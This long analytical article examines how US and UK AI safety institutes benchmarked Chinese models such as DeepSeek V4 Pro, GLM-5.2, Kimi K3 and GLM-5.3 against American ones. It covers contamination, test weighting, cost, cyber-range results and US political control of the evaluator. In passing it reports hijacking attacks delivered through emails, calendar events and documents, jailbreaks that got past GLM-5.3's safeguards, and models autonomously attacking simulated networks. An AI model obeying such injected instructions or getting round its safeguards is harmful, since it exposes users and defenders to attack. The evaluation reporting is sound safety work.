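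CTF-Archive is public, though some press accounts describe it as non-public, like PortBench. CAISI built the benchmark from challenges on a training platform run by Arizona State University and calls it public in the GLM-5.2 report. Only PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 are held-out tests, whose questions the public can't see. "Semi-private" is a weaker guarantee, since a limited number of outside parties may have seen the puzzles.

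### Contamination

If DeepSeek's training data had included questions from public benchmarks, V4 Pro would look strong on public tests and weaker on private ones. The software results fit this pattern. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on the private PortBench.

A developer can also get this result without training on any test questions, by training the model heavily on similar tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, writes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks. The model's scores would then be real but would overstate how well it handles unfamiliar work.

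However, two of CAISI's results suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation. V4 Pro did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public, so private questions can't account for that gap. And GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored near or above 90% in mathematics, 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, 41% on PortBench and 32% on CTF-Archive, which is almost the same profile as V4 Pro's. Either both developers tuned their models towards public tests, or less capable models generally do well on short exam questions and fall behind on long, difficult tasks. CAISI's results don't establish which explanation is right, but they show that the pattern isn't limited to Chinese models.

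An agent with internet access may also look up the answers to a public test while taking it. NIST has described agents finding walkthroughs for Cybench's hacking challenges and, in SWE-Bench Verified, newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. CAISI reported no such problem with V4 Pro.

A Chinese critic could also object that the American companies may have had more opportunity to see the private test questions. In its July tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled but sent questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. If it did the same in April, DeepSeek never received the PortBench tasks, but the systems hosting the American models did. There is no evidence that either company trained on them, but contracts that forbid storing or reusing the data would matter more to a rival than CAISI's description of PortBench as uncontaminated.

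### DeepSeek's choice of tests

DeepSeek's technical report compares V4 with American models on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, where V4 looks roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result to check that its own installation worked. It did not find that DeepSeek's scores were false. The disagreement is mostly about which tests to count.

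The disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek is also narrower than CAISI's comparison suggests. CAISI inferred the two-month lag from DeepSeek's benchmark scores, but DeepSeek's own paper puts V4 roughly three to six months behind the leading models, compared with CAISI's eight. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, points out that the paper places V4's reasoning and agent abilities near those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Opus 4.5.

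### CAISI's choice and weighting of tests

Florian Brand made the most detailed criticism of the evaluation in the newsletter he writes with Nathan Lambert. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) attributes the large gap in Elo scores to the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst. It notes that CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive and estimated the rest, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

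The weighting supports their argument. CTF-Archive is the only cyber test in the table and ARC-AGI-2 the only test of abstract reasoning, so each carries a full fifth of the weight. PortBench carries half of the fifth for software. Together the three make up half of the total, although they are only a third of the benchmarks. In plain percentages, V4 Pro's average deficit to GPT-5.5 is 14 points if every benchmark counts equally and 20 if every domain does. (CAISI's fit also drew on older benchmarks, so the exact weights may have been different.)

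CAISI's weighting could still be reasonable. If each benchmark had equal weight, mathematics would count for a third of the total, even though the three mathematics tests barely distinguish the four models, which all scored at least 90% on them. But there is no neutral rule for giving abstract puzzles as much weight as all of software engineering. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of its table of results for GLM-5.2 two months later, so the lags in the two reports may not be strictly comparable.

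CAISI says that it committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance and did not select any on the basis of results. This precaution is valuable because it prevents CAISI from dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well, but the claim would be more convincing if CAISI had pointed to a list published before the test. Committing in advance also doesn't explain how CAISI chose which areas to test. Its 2025 report had already found DeepSeek weakest in cyber and software tasks, so a suite that gives those areas two fifths of the weight was likely to produce a large gap. CAISI has good reasons to care about hacking ability whichever country comes out ahead, but a rival government might want other subjects to count for more.

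The cyber score is the least well-supported number in the table. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 CTF-Archive challenges and used IRT to estimate how it would have done on the rest. This is legitimate if the challenges it ran were representative and the model's ability was consistent, but CAISI does not say how many it ran, and in July it was still reporting the same estimate of 32%. The ARC-AGI-2 scoring is a smaller problem. CAISI used the average score across tasks for every model, so its figures differ from those on the official leaderboard but are comparable with each other.

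Brand also objects to the scaffold. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in more elaborate coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode. He points out that tests with simple scaffolds suggest AI can't move a large program into another language, yet it has moved the JavaScript software Bun from Zig to Rust, changing a million lines of code. He is right that CAISI's scores are a poor guide to what models can do with the best tools. As with the 2025 report, though, better tools would probably raise the American scores too. Lambert agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but believes the closed models are further ahead than Brand thinks.

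The evidence supports part of each side's case. V4 Pro was clearly behind the best American models on difficult, long or unfamiliar tasks, and DeepSeek's choice of tests made this hard to see. But the size of the gap depends heavily on three tests. CAISI did not finish one of them, and no outsider can run another.

### The cost comparison

CAISI's cost finding favoured DeepSeek, unlike the one in its 2025 report. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher across all seven. CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved.

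The cost comparison includes only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded the others because they did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. The price filter is questionable, because price per token is a poor guide to total cost. CAISI also left out PortBench, because its cost method could not handle the benchmark's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, because the GPT-5.4 mini run failed.

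The two companies' prices help explain why the results vary so much. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. But it charged less for output ($3.48 against $4.50) and about a fifth as much for input the system had already stored. V4 Pro is therefore likely to be a better deal for an agent that keeps rereading the same files than for a user who submits many long, unrelated documents.

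### Other estimates of the gap

Other estimates of the gap published in 2026 range from near parity to about nine months. They differ partly because they use different tests and partly because they convert scores into time differently.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index since 2023 by seven months on average, close to CAISI's eight, with a range of four to 14. Like CAISI, Epoch uses IRT, but it applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it estimates each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI's version assumes that this sharpness is the same for every task.

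In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by only four months since January. This isn't quite a comparison of Chinese and American models, because some open models are American, although leading Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 are among the strongest open ones. Their test for whether an open model had caught up matters more. An open model passed if it came out ahead of an older closed model in at least 5% of repeated recalculations of the index from resampled benchmark scores. This favors the open model when the scores are uncertain, so noisier data would make the gap look shorter. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed one's, the gap grew to six months.

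A third way of using Epoch's figures gives an even longer gap. The open models were on average 8 points behind, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes almost seven months to advance 8 points. The same index can therefore give a gap of four, six or seven months, depending on how points are converted into months. Brand compares ECI estimates of three to seven months with CAISI's eight, but some of that difference may come from the conversion method rather than the models or the tests.

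The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives the shortest gaps in months. In July 2026 the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used it to compare Kimi K3, a new Moonshot model, with American models. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American models closest to it in score, or 2.9 months by trend lines. On a preliminary ECI score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or 6.1 by trend lines. The analyst attributes the difference to the makeup of the Artificial Analysis index, in which agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the score and fixed weights don't account for how difficult each test is. The index may thus be a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to performance on the hardest problems.

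CAISI's May chart covers only publicly released models, so its lag could understate the gap between the models that American and Chinese laboratories have, if American companies hold back more capable models than Chinese ones do. Anthropic announced one restricted model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would match it in March 2027, 11 months later.

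Stanford University's AI Index appears to contradict all of these estimates. It concluded in April that the "US-China AI model performance gap has effectively closed", citing the best American model's lead of only 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

A small percentage difference in scores can correspond to a gap of many months. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 and Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, a difference of only 4%, but those 6.6 points amount to more than five months of progress at the recent rate. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same 6.6-point gap would be a difference of 11%. Readers can learn little from such percentages about how far behind a country is unless they also know how fast scores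 on that scale have been rising.

Critics also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's chart with a fairly constant one on the Artificial Analysis index, and says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The indexes do differ, but this is weak evidence of political motives, since Epoch's non-governmental figures are much closer to CAISI's. In its text, CAISI said only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, and did not list a widening gap among its findings. More recently, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and other pressures.

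Eight months is therefore at the high end of the estimates for early 2026, but not an outlier. A fair range for the overall gap then is four to eight months. The gap was probably longer for difficult software and cyber tasks and close to zero for competition mathematics.

### The method CAISI promised

In the May report, CAISI said it planned to publish a more detailed account of its method "in the near future" and a full description of PortBench at a later date. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

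CAISI has released some of the missing details. The appendix to its GLM-5.2 report defines frontier models, gives the starting point of the trend lines and explains how CAISI calculated the uncertainty around them. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) referred readers to "prior published reports" for the method. NIST's AI 800-3 report covers statistical models for benchmark results but not how to calculate a lag in months.

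The most useful thing CAISI could add is the table of results behind the fit, showing whether each model solved each task. A statistician in Beijing or London could then recalculate the models' abilities, try other weights and see how much the eight-month gap depends on PortBench or the unfinished cyber test. CAISI could publish the table without revealing private questions, because the calculation needs only task numbers and results.

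## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, tested by the United States and Britain

As long as CAISI does not release its task-by-task results, the best check on its findings is for another laboratory to test the same model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was tested by several organizations. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the same month, and SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also tested the model. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

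### The separate tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability on two public benchmarks. The first, CTF-Archive, it had also used on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The second, ExploitBench, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University and covers 41 known security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, and earns more credit the more control it gains over the target. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit on ExploitBench and solved 39.3% of CTF-Archive, compared with 38.1% and 48.4% for Opus 4.8. After adding older cyber tests and applying its exam-scoring method, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

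UK AISI used its own tasks, which include 70 short ones, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to problems for a specialist with ten years' experience. It also has cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model must attack from start to finish. The best documented range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

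| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | ExploitBench (41 flaws), CTF-Archive (285 challenges) | 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty |
| Long simulated attacks | none | "The Last Ones" and other ranges |
| Budget | 300 messages per ExploitBench task; 1 million weighted tokens per CTF-Archive task | five attempts of 2.5 million tokens per short task; 100 million tokens per range attempt |
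| Where GLM-5.2 ran | CAISI's own cloud servers | not on Z.ai's service |
| Closest American model | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on ranges |

The two institutes used different tasks and budgets, and both matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model, Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the match doesn't depend on one institute's tasks. UK AISI found that the match held at all four levels of difficulty. It also held in a second run with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. Opus 4.6 came out four months before GLM-5.2, so four months is a well-supported figure for the gap on short hacking tasks.

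The gap was wider on the long attacks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled, which left it about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The private evaluator Irregular saw a similar pattern when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did better on bounded technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research on real software.

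UK AISI reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This estimate is too generous to V4 Pro. On short tasks, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. But on the long-attack range "The Last Ones", it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. V4 Pro's gap on that test must therefore be longer than seven months. There is good evidence that the gap is narrowing on short tasks but little that it is narrowing on long attacks, and the 2025 figures come from internal tests that UK AISI hasn't published in detail.

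The four-month gap also hides how far ahead the best American models were by June. In April, UK AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, well over twice GLM-5.2's score. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch, SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and found that it refused none of them. This is compatible with CAISI's results, in which GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose and none of the exploit-building tasks without one.

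SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused, so the benchmark cannot show how far GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.7.

### Results in GLM-5.2's favour

Some of CAISI's findings were favorable to Z.ai. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked, though they had four different goals and were delivered through an email, a calendar event or a document. Public jailbreaks often made the model's answers to harmful questions less detailed. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in the test, though many more than the American ones. CAISI also judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release.

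The institute put the hijacking result near the top of its report, which it would hardly have done if it were determined to make Chinese models look bad. The result is better evidence of good faith than the praise for GLM-5.2's capability, because a strong Chinese model also helps people in Washington who want more money for American ones. It also weakens the case against Chinese AI that officials built on CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek.

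This makes crude bias, such as suppressing an unwelcome result, unlikely, but an evaluator can also favour one side by choosing what to measure. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has no cost comparison, although in May DeepSeek V4 Pro had been cheaper than its American rival on most benchmarks. UK AISI did compare costs. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at list prices and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The difference was far larger for V4 Pro, at $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only CAISI's report would have missed one of the main reasons people use Chinese models. But CAISI also left out its test of political content, which would probably have counted against GLM-5.2, so the omissions don't all favour the American side.

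UK AISI also says that it probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment a week later. They found that the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but "significantly below" the leading American models.

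Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 failed on all 41 tasks to achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. This difference is much too large to be luck, because a model that fails all 41 tasks is unlikely to have more than a 9% chance of success on similar ones.

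On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. One success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and seven with a rate from 35% to 93%, so the average number of steps is a better guide to the size of the gap.

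The single completion still shows that an open-weight model can take over a small, badly defended network without help once it has a way in. The institutes are cautious about generalizing from this result. The simulated network has no defenders, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route through existed, so most real companies would be harder to attack.

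The institutes call the assessment preliminary and say they ran only a selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't explain. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, four days after the report, so the institutes were presumably using a copy on someone else's servers. If so, they lacked the control that CAISI had over GLM-5.2, and whoever ran the servers could have seen the tasks. UK AISI planned to repeat its fuller set of tests once the weights were public.

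This limited selection especially weakens Kimi K3's position on the report's chart of overall cyber ability over time. That position comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions draw on more tasks from more areas. The institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error to reflect this, but a margin of this kind covers only chance variation among tasks like the 41 in the benchmark, not the possibility that skill at attacking one component of one browser is a poor guide to hacking in general.

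CAISI's own figures for GLM-5.2's rivals show that even a large lead on one benchmark can be reversed on another. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 came out ahead by 5 on CTF-Archive. Kimi K3's overall position could therefore be too high or too low, although its weaker result on "The Last Ones" makes it unlikely that it matched the best American models.

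### Safeguards on or off

The joint report, like CAISI's own, takes its capability scores for American models from versions with their system-level safeguards switched off. This may be fair or unfair, depending on what the reader wants to know.

Turning the filters off is the right choice for comparing what the models can do. With the filters on, every blocked request would count as a failure, and the American models would look less capable than they are. SaferAI's unfinished test of Opus 4.7 shows what happens when the filters stay on. All models kept the refusals their developers had trained into them, which could have lowered the Chinese scores. This probably made little difference, since neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to build exploits. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's short tasks, but it usually complied after a few more tries.

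The same scores are misleading as a measure of how much help a criminal can get. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench without its filters, but the public can't use it without them. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, and anyone can download it and use its full ability. An attacker may well get more help from the weaker model. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report includes separate safeguard tests. One counted how many messages each model completed on exploit-building tasks before it refused or a filter stopped it. The Kimi K3 report has no such comparison, so it establishes that American models are better at hacking, but not that attackers can get more help from them.

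UK AISI doesn't state in its gap analysis whether the closed models had their filters on. If some did, their scores would be too low and the true gap would be longer than 4 to 7 months.

Testing without filters also means that a Chinese laboratory, which can't get those versions, can't check the American scores.

### Why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and then 24

CAISI's assessment of 8 July gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, give or take 0.9, while the joint report gives it 24%. Neither institute explains the difference.

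The difference could be due to chance, but that is not very likely. CAISI's charts show standard errors, and if the 0.9 is also a standard error, two identical runs would differ by this much only about one time in 25. A change of set-up is a better explanation. For its July assessment, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect instead of using the original software, and adjusted the scaffold to resemble the public version closely. The joint report describes its set-up in less detail, and the institutes may have used a different scaffold or a different copy of the model. They also revised the report on 12 August without noting what they had changed.

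When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it listed the older GLM-5.2 at 24.4 on ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity* (Jessie, 2026), a post from EvoLink, which sells access to AI models. That rounds to the joint report's 24. The simplest explanation is that the joint report and Z.ai both used something close to the public version of the benchmark, and that CAISI's rebuilt version was slightly harsher. This is a guess, but either institute could easily confirm or refute it.

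Kimi K3 ranks above GLM-5.2 either way, but the 2.6-point shift in the score of an unchanged model is about a third of the 8-point gap between the two. Comparing Kimi K3's 32% with the 38.1% that Opus 4.8 scored in CAISI's earlier report would be unwise, because nobody outside the institutes knows whether the American models' scores shifted as well.

The match with Z.ai's figure is also mildly reassuring. Z.ai published the old model's score to show how much better the new one was, so it had a reason to make the old score look low, but its figure was no lower than the institutes'.

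### GLM-5.3 and the response from Z.ai

Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai appears to have replied publicly to the July reports. CAISI had noted that Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, with hacking as one of its main selling points.

Z.ai says in its description of *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It says cyber ability grew "faster than we expected". It claims the best result of any model on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, and more than double GLM-5.2's scores on building exploits. By Z.ai's own figures, though, GLM-5.3 was still well behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, scoring 54.4 against 78.

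Z.ai also defended releasing such a model. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported its argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. One observer they quoted saw this as a sign that Chinese companies are managing the risks of open weights in more sophisticated ways. Critics replied that such protections are hard to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

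American companies were more alarmed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this good at hacking would speed up attacks. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be excessive, citing Kimi K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution in the joint test. The argument was weak because a test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is little evidence of what Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do, and later tests of GLM-5.3 itself did not support the article's suggestion.

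In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). This supports Z.ai's claim to lead the open models. Japan's AI Safety Institute supported the claim about exploits, reporting on 30 October that GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

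As with Kimi K3, a single benchmark is not enough to place GLM-5.3. Other tests suggest that it was further from the frontier than its ExploitBench score implies. The 54.4 that Z.ai reported is close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only four months earlier. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI's broader index of cyber ability puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it fell short of the leading models.

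The evaluators agree least about safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, and report that the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their protections on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was comparing GLM-5.3 with its own models, so this result needs confirmation more than most. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 moderately resistant to public jailbreaks. GLM-5.3 may be easier to manipulate than its predecessor, or Anthropic may have used more effective techniques. Running the same attacks on both models, preferably at a laboratory that sells neither, would test these explanations.

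### Whether two allies count as independent

CAISI and UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and were reasonably independent, so each could catch mistakes the other made. If one institute had installed the model badly or chosen odd tasks, the other's results would not have been affected. Some errors could still affect both, because CAISI runs its tests on UK AISI's software and both institutes compare Chinese models with the same few American ones.

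The joint test of Kimi K3 gives less of this protection, even though it carries both institutes' names. The report contains one set of scores, and readers can't tell whether the two teams obtained them separately or ever disagreed. Britain clearly added a second kind of test, its range "The Last Ones", which makes the report broader because ExploitBench covers only one narrow skill. But two separate reports, with any differences left in, would have been more convincing than one agreed text.

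The two institutes are less independent in their interest in the outcome. Britain is an American ally, so a British finding that Chinese models lag is unlikely to persuade Beijing. UK AISI does frame the subject differently, however. CAISI's charts compare the United States with "PRC" models, whereas UK AISI compares closed models with open ones, never mentions China in its analysis, and spends a paragraph on the benefits of open weights. It is useful to know that the institutes reached the same comparison with Opus 4.6 despite these different framings, but it would be more useful to know whether either would have published a result that embarrassed the other.

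The agreement is very useful to a government in Jakarta or Brasília that is deciding whether to use GLM-5.2, because such a government mainly worries about whether the numbers are right. A Chinese official who suspects the West of choosing tests to suit itself has no reason to be reassured by a second Western institute, or by Japan's. That official should be most persuaded by the agreement with Z.ai, whose own figures put GLM-5.2 at about 24 on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5.

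## Who decides what the US evaluator tests and publishes

CAISI is an office of the Commerce Department, so the department and the White House can decide what it does, who runs it and which of its reports are published. Since 2025 they have openly rewritten its duties and replaced its director. According to press accounts, they also held back its reports in June 2026.

### The mandate

The centre grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and Trump's AI Action Plan then directed it both to evaluate Chinese models and to collaborate with leading American developers.

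NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current duties as assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" AI systems, tracking the use of foreign systems, and looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. The center is also the American industry's main government contact for testing and makes voluntary agreements with developers. It represents US interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and working for US dominance of international standards.

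These duties can conflict. If CAISI found that an American model was easy to hijack, publishing the result would warn users, but it would also upset a company that cooperates voluntarily and give foreign regulators an argument for the rules that CAISI has a duty to resist. The same finding about a Chinese model would not create this conflict. Lutnick ran the department that oversees CAISI, and he used the 2025 DeepSeek report to declare American dominance.

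The combination also has a benefit, though. CAISI's relationships with American companies presumably helped it get versions of their models with some filters switched off, which made its capability comparisons fairer.

The list does not require CAISI to publish its results or to treat results for American and Chinese models alike. But its evaluations of national security risks are unclassified, so it could in principle publish much of that work.

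### The new name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The next day NIST updated *Super intelligence*, a topic page it first published in 2017. By 28 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called "recently renamed". The order probably prompted the renaming.

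The centre's duties seem to have stayed the same. The current text closely follows the 2025 mandate, as quoted by SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows science policy, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The new name is still a sign of who controls the agency's language. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. A measurement agency now uses the word for models that fail more than half the tasks in its own software test. It also had to adopt the term before it was defined, because the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

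### From new agreements to a pause on reports

CAISI changed directors in spring 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was pushed out after four days and that Chris Fall replaced him. Axios does not report who forced Burns out or why.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website within a week.

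Later in May the White House cancelled the signing of an executive order on advanced models at short notice, according to AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026). Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, and the signed order allows up to 30. The draft also had the agencies consult NIST's director directly, while the signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary still acts through NIST's director, so this second change is smaller than it sounds.

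CAISI's absence from the order matters more. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", which developers may then choose to share with the government early. NIST has only a consulting role in the programme, and the order does not list it among the bodies the NSA's director consults about the threshold. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for telling the public.

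On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. CAISI would continue testing internally. The instruction came amid worry that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may have mattered as much as the danger. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, quotes a statement from a White House spokeswoman that neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

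AIP reported that in the same weeks the White House removed civil service protections from about 8,000 federal posts, including those of senior policy advisers at NIST. It is unclear whether any of these advisers work on model evaluations. If they do, they now have more reason to avoid an unwelcome finding, because the government can fire them more easily.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the pause in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted the NSA's role but asked Cairncross and the White House science policy director, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

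Three weeks later, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed within a week, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. Either the pause was short or it did not cover Chinese models, and the administration does not appear to have explained which. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the agencies finished the framework for voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline, but the White House also would not comment on whether it would release the document.

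### Publishing only the rival's results

NIST's list of the centre's news is consistent with the pause having applied to American models. All three model evaluations listed after 9 June are of Chinese models, and those reports include American models only for comparison.

But the imbalance predates the pause. CAISI had already published full evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and seems to have published nothing comparable on an American model. NIST's list includes a joint American and British test of a model before its release, but that was done when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The June instruction may therefore have changed less of what the public sees than Gizmodo's headline suggests.

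The centre still publishes guidance on methods. Its November draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Some results may also reach the public through partners. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. According to FedScoop, the government chose the subject, but Scale reported the results for roughly 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right.

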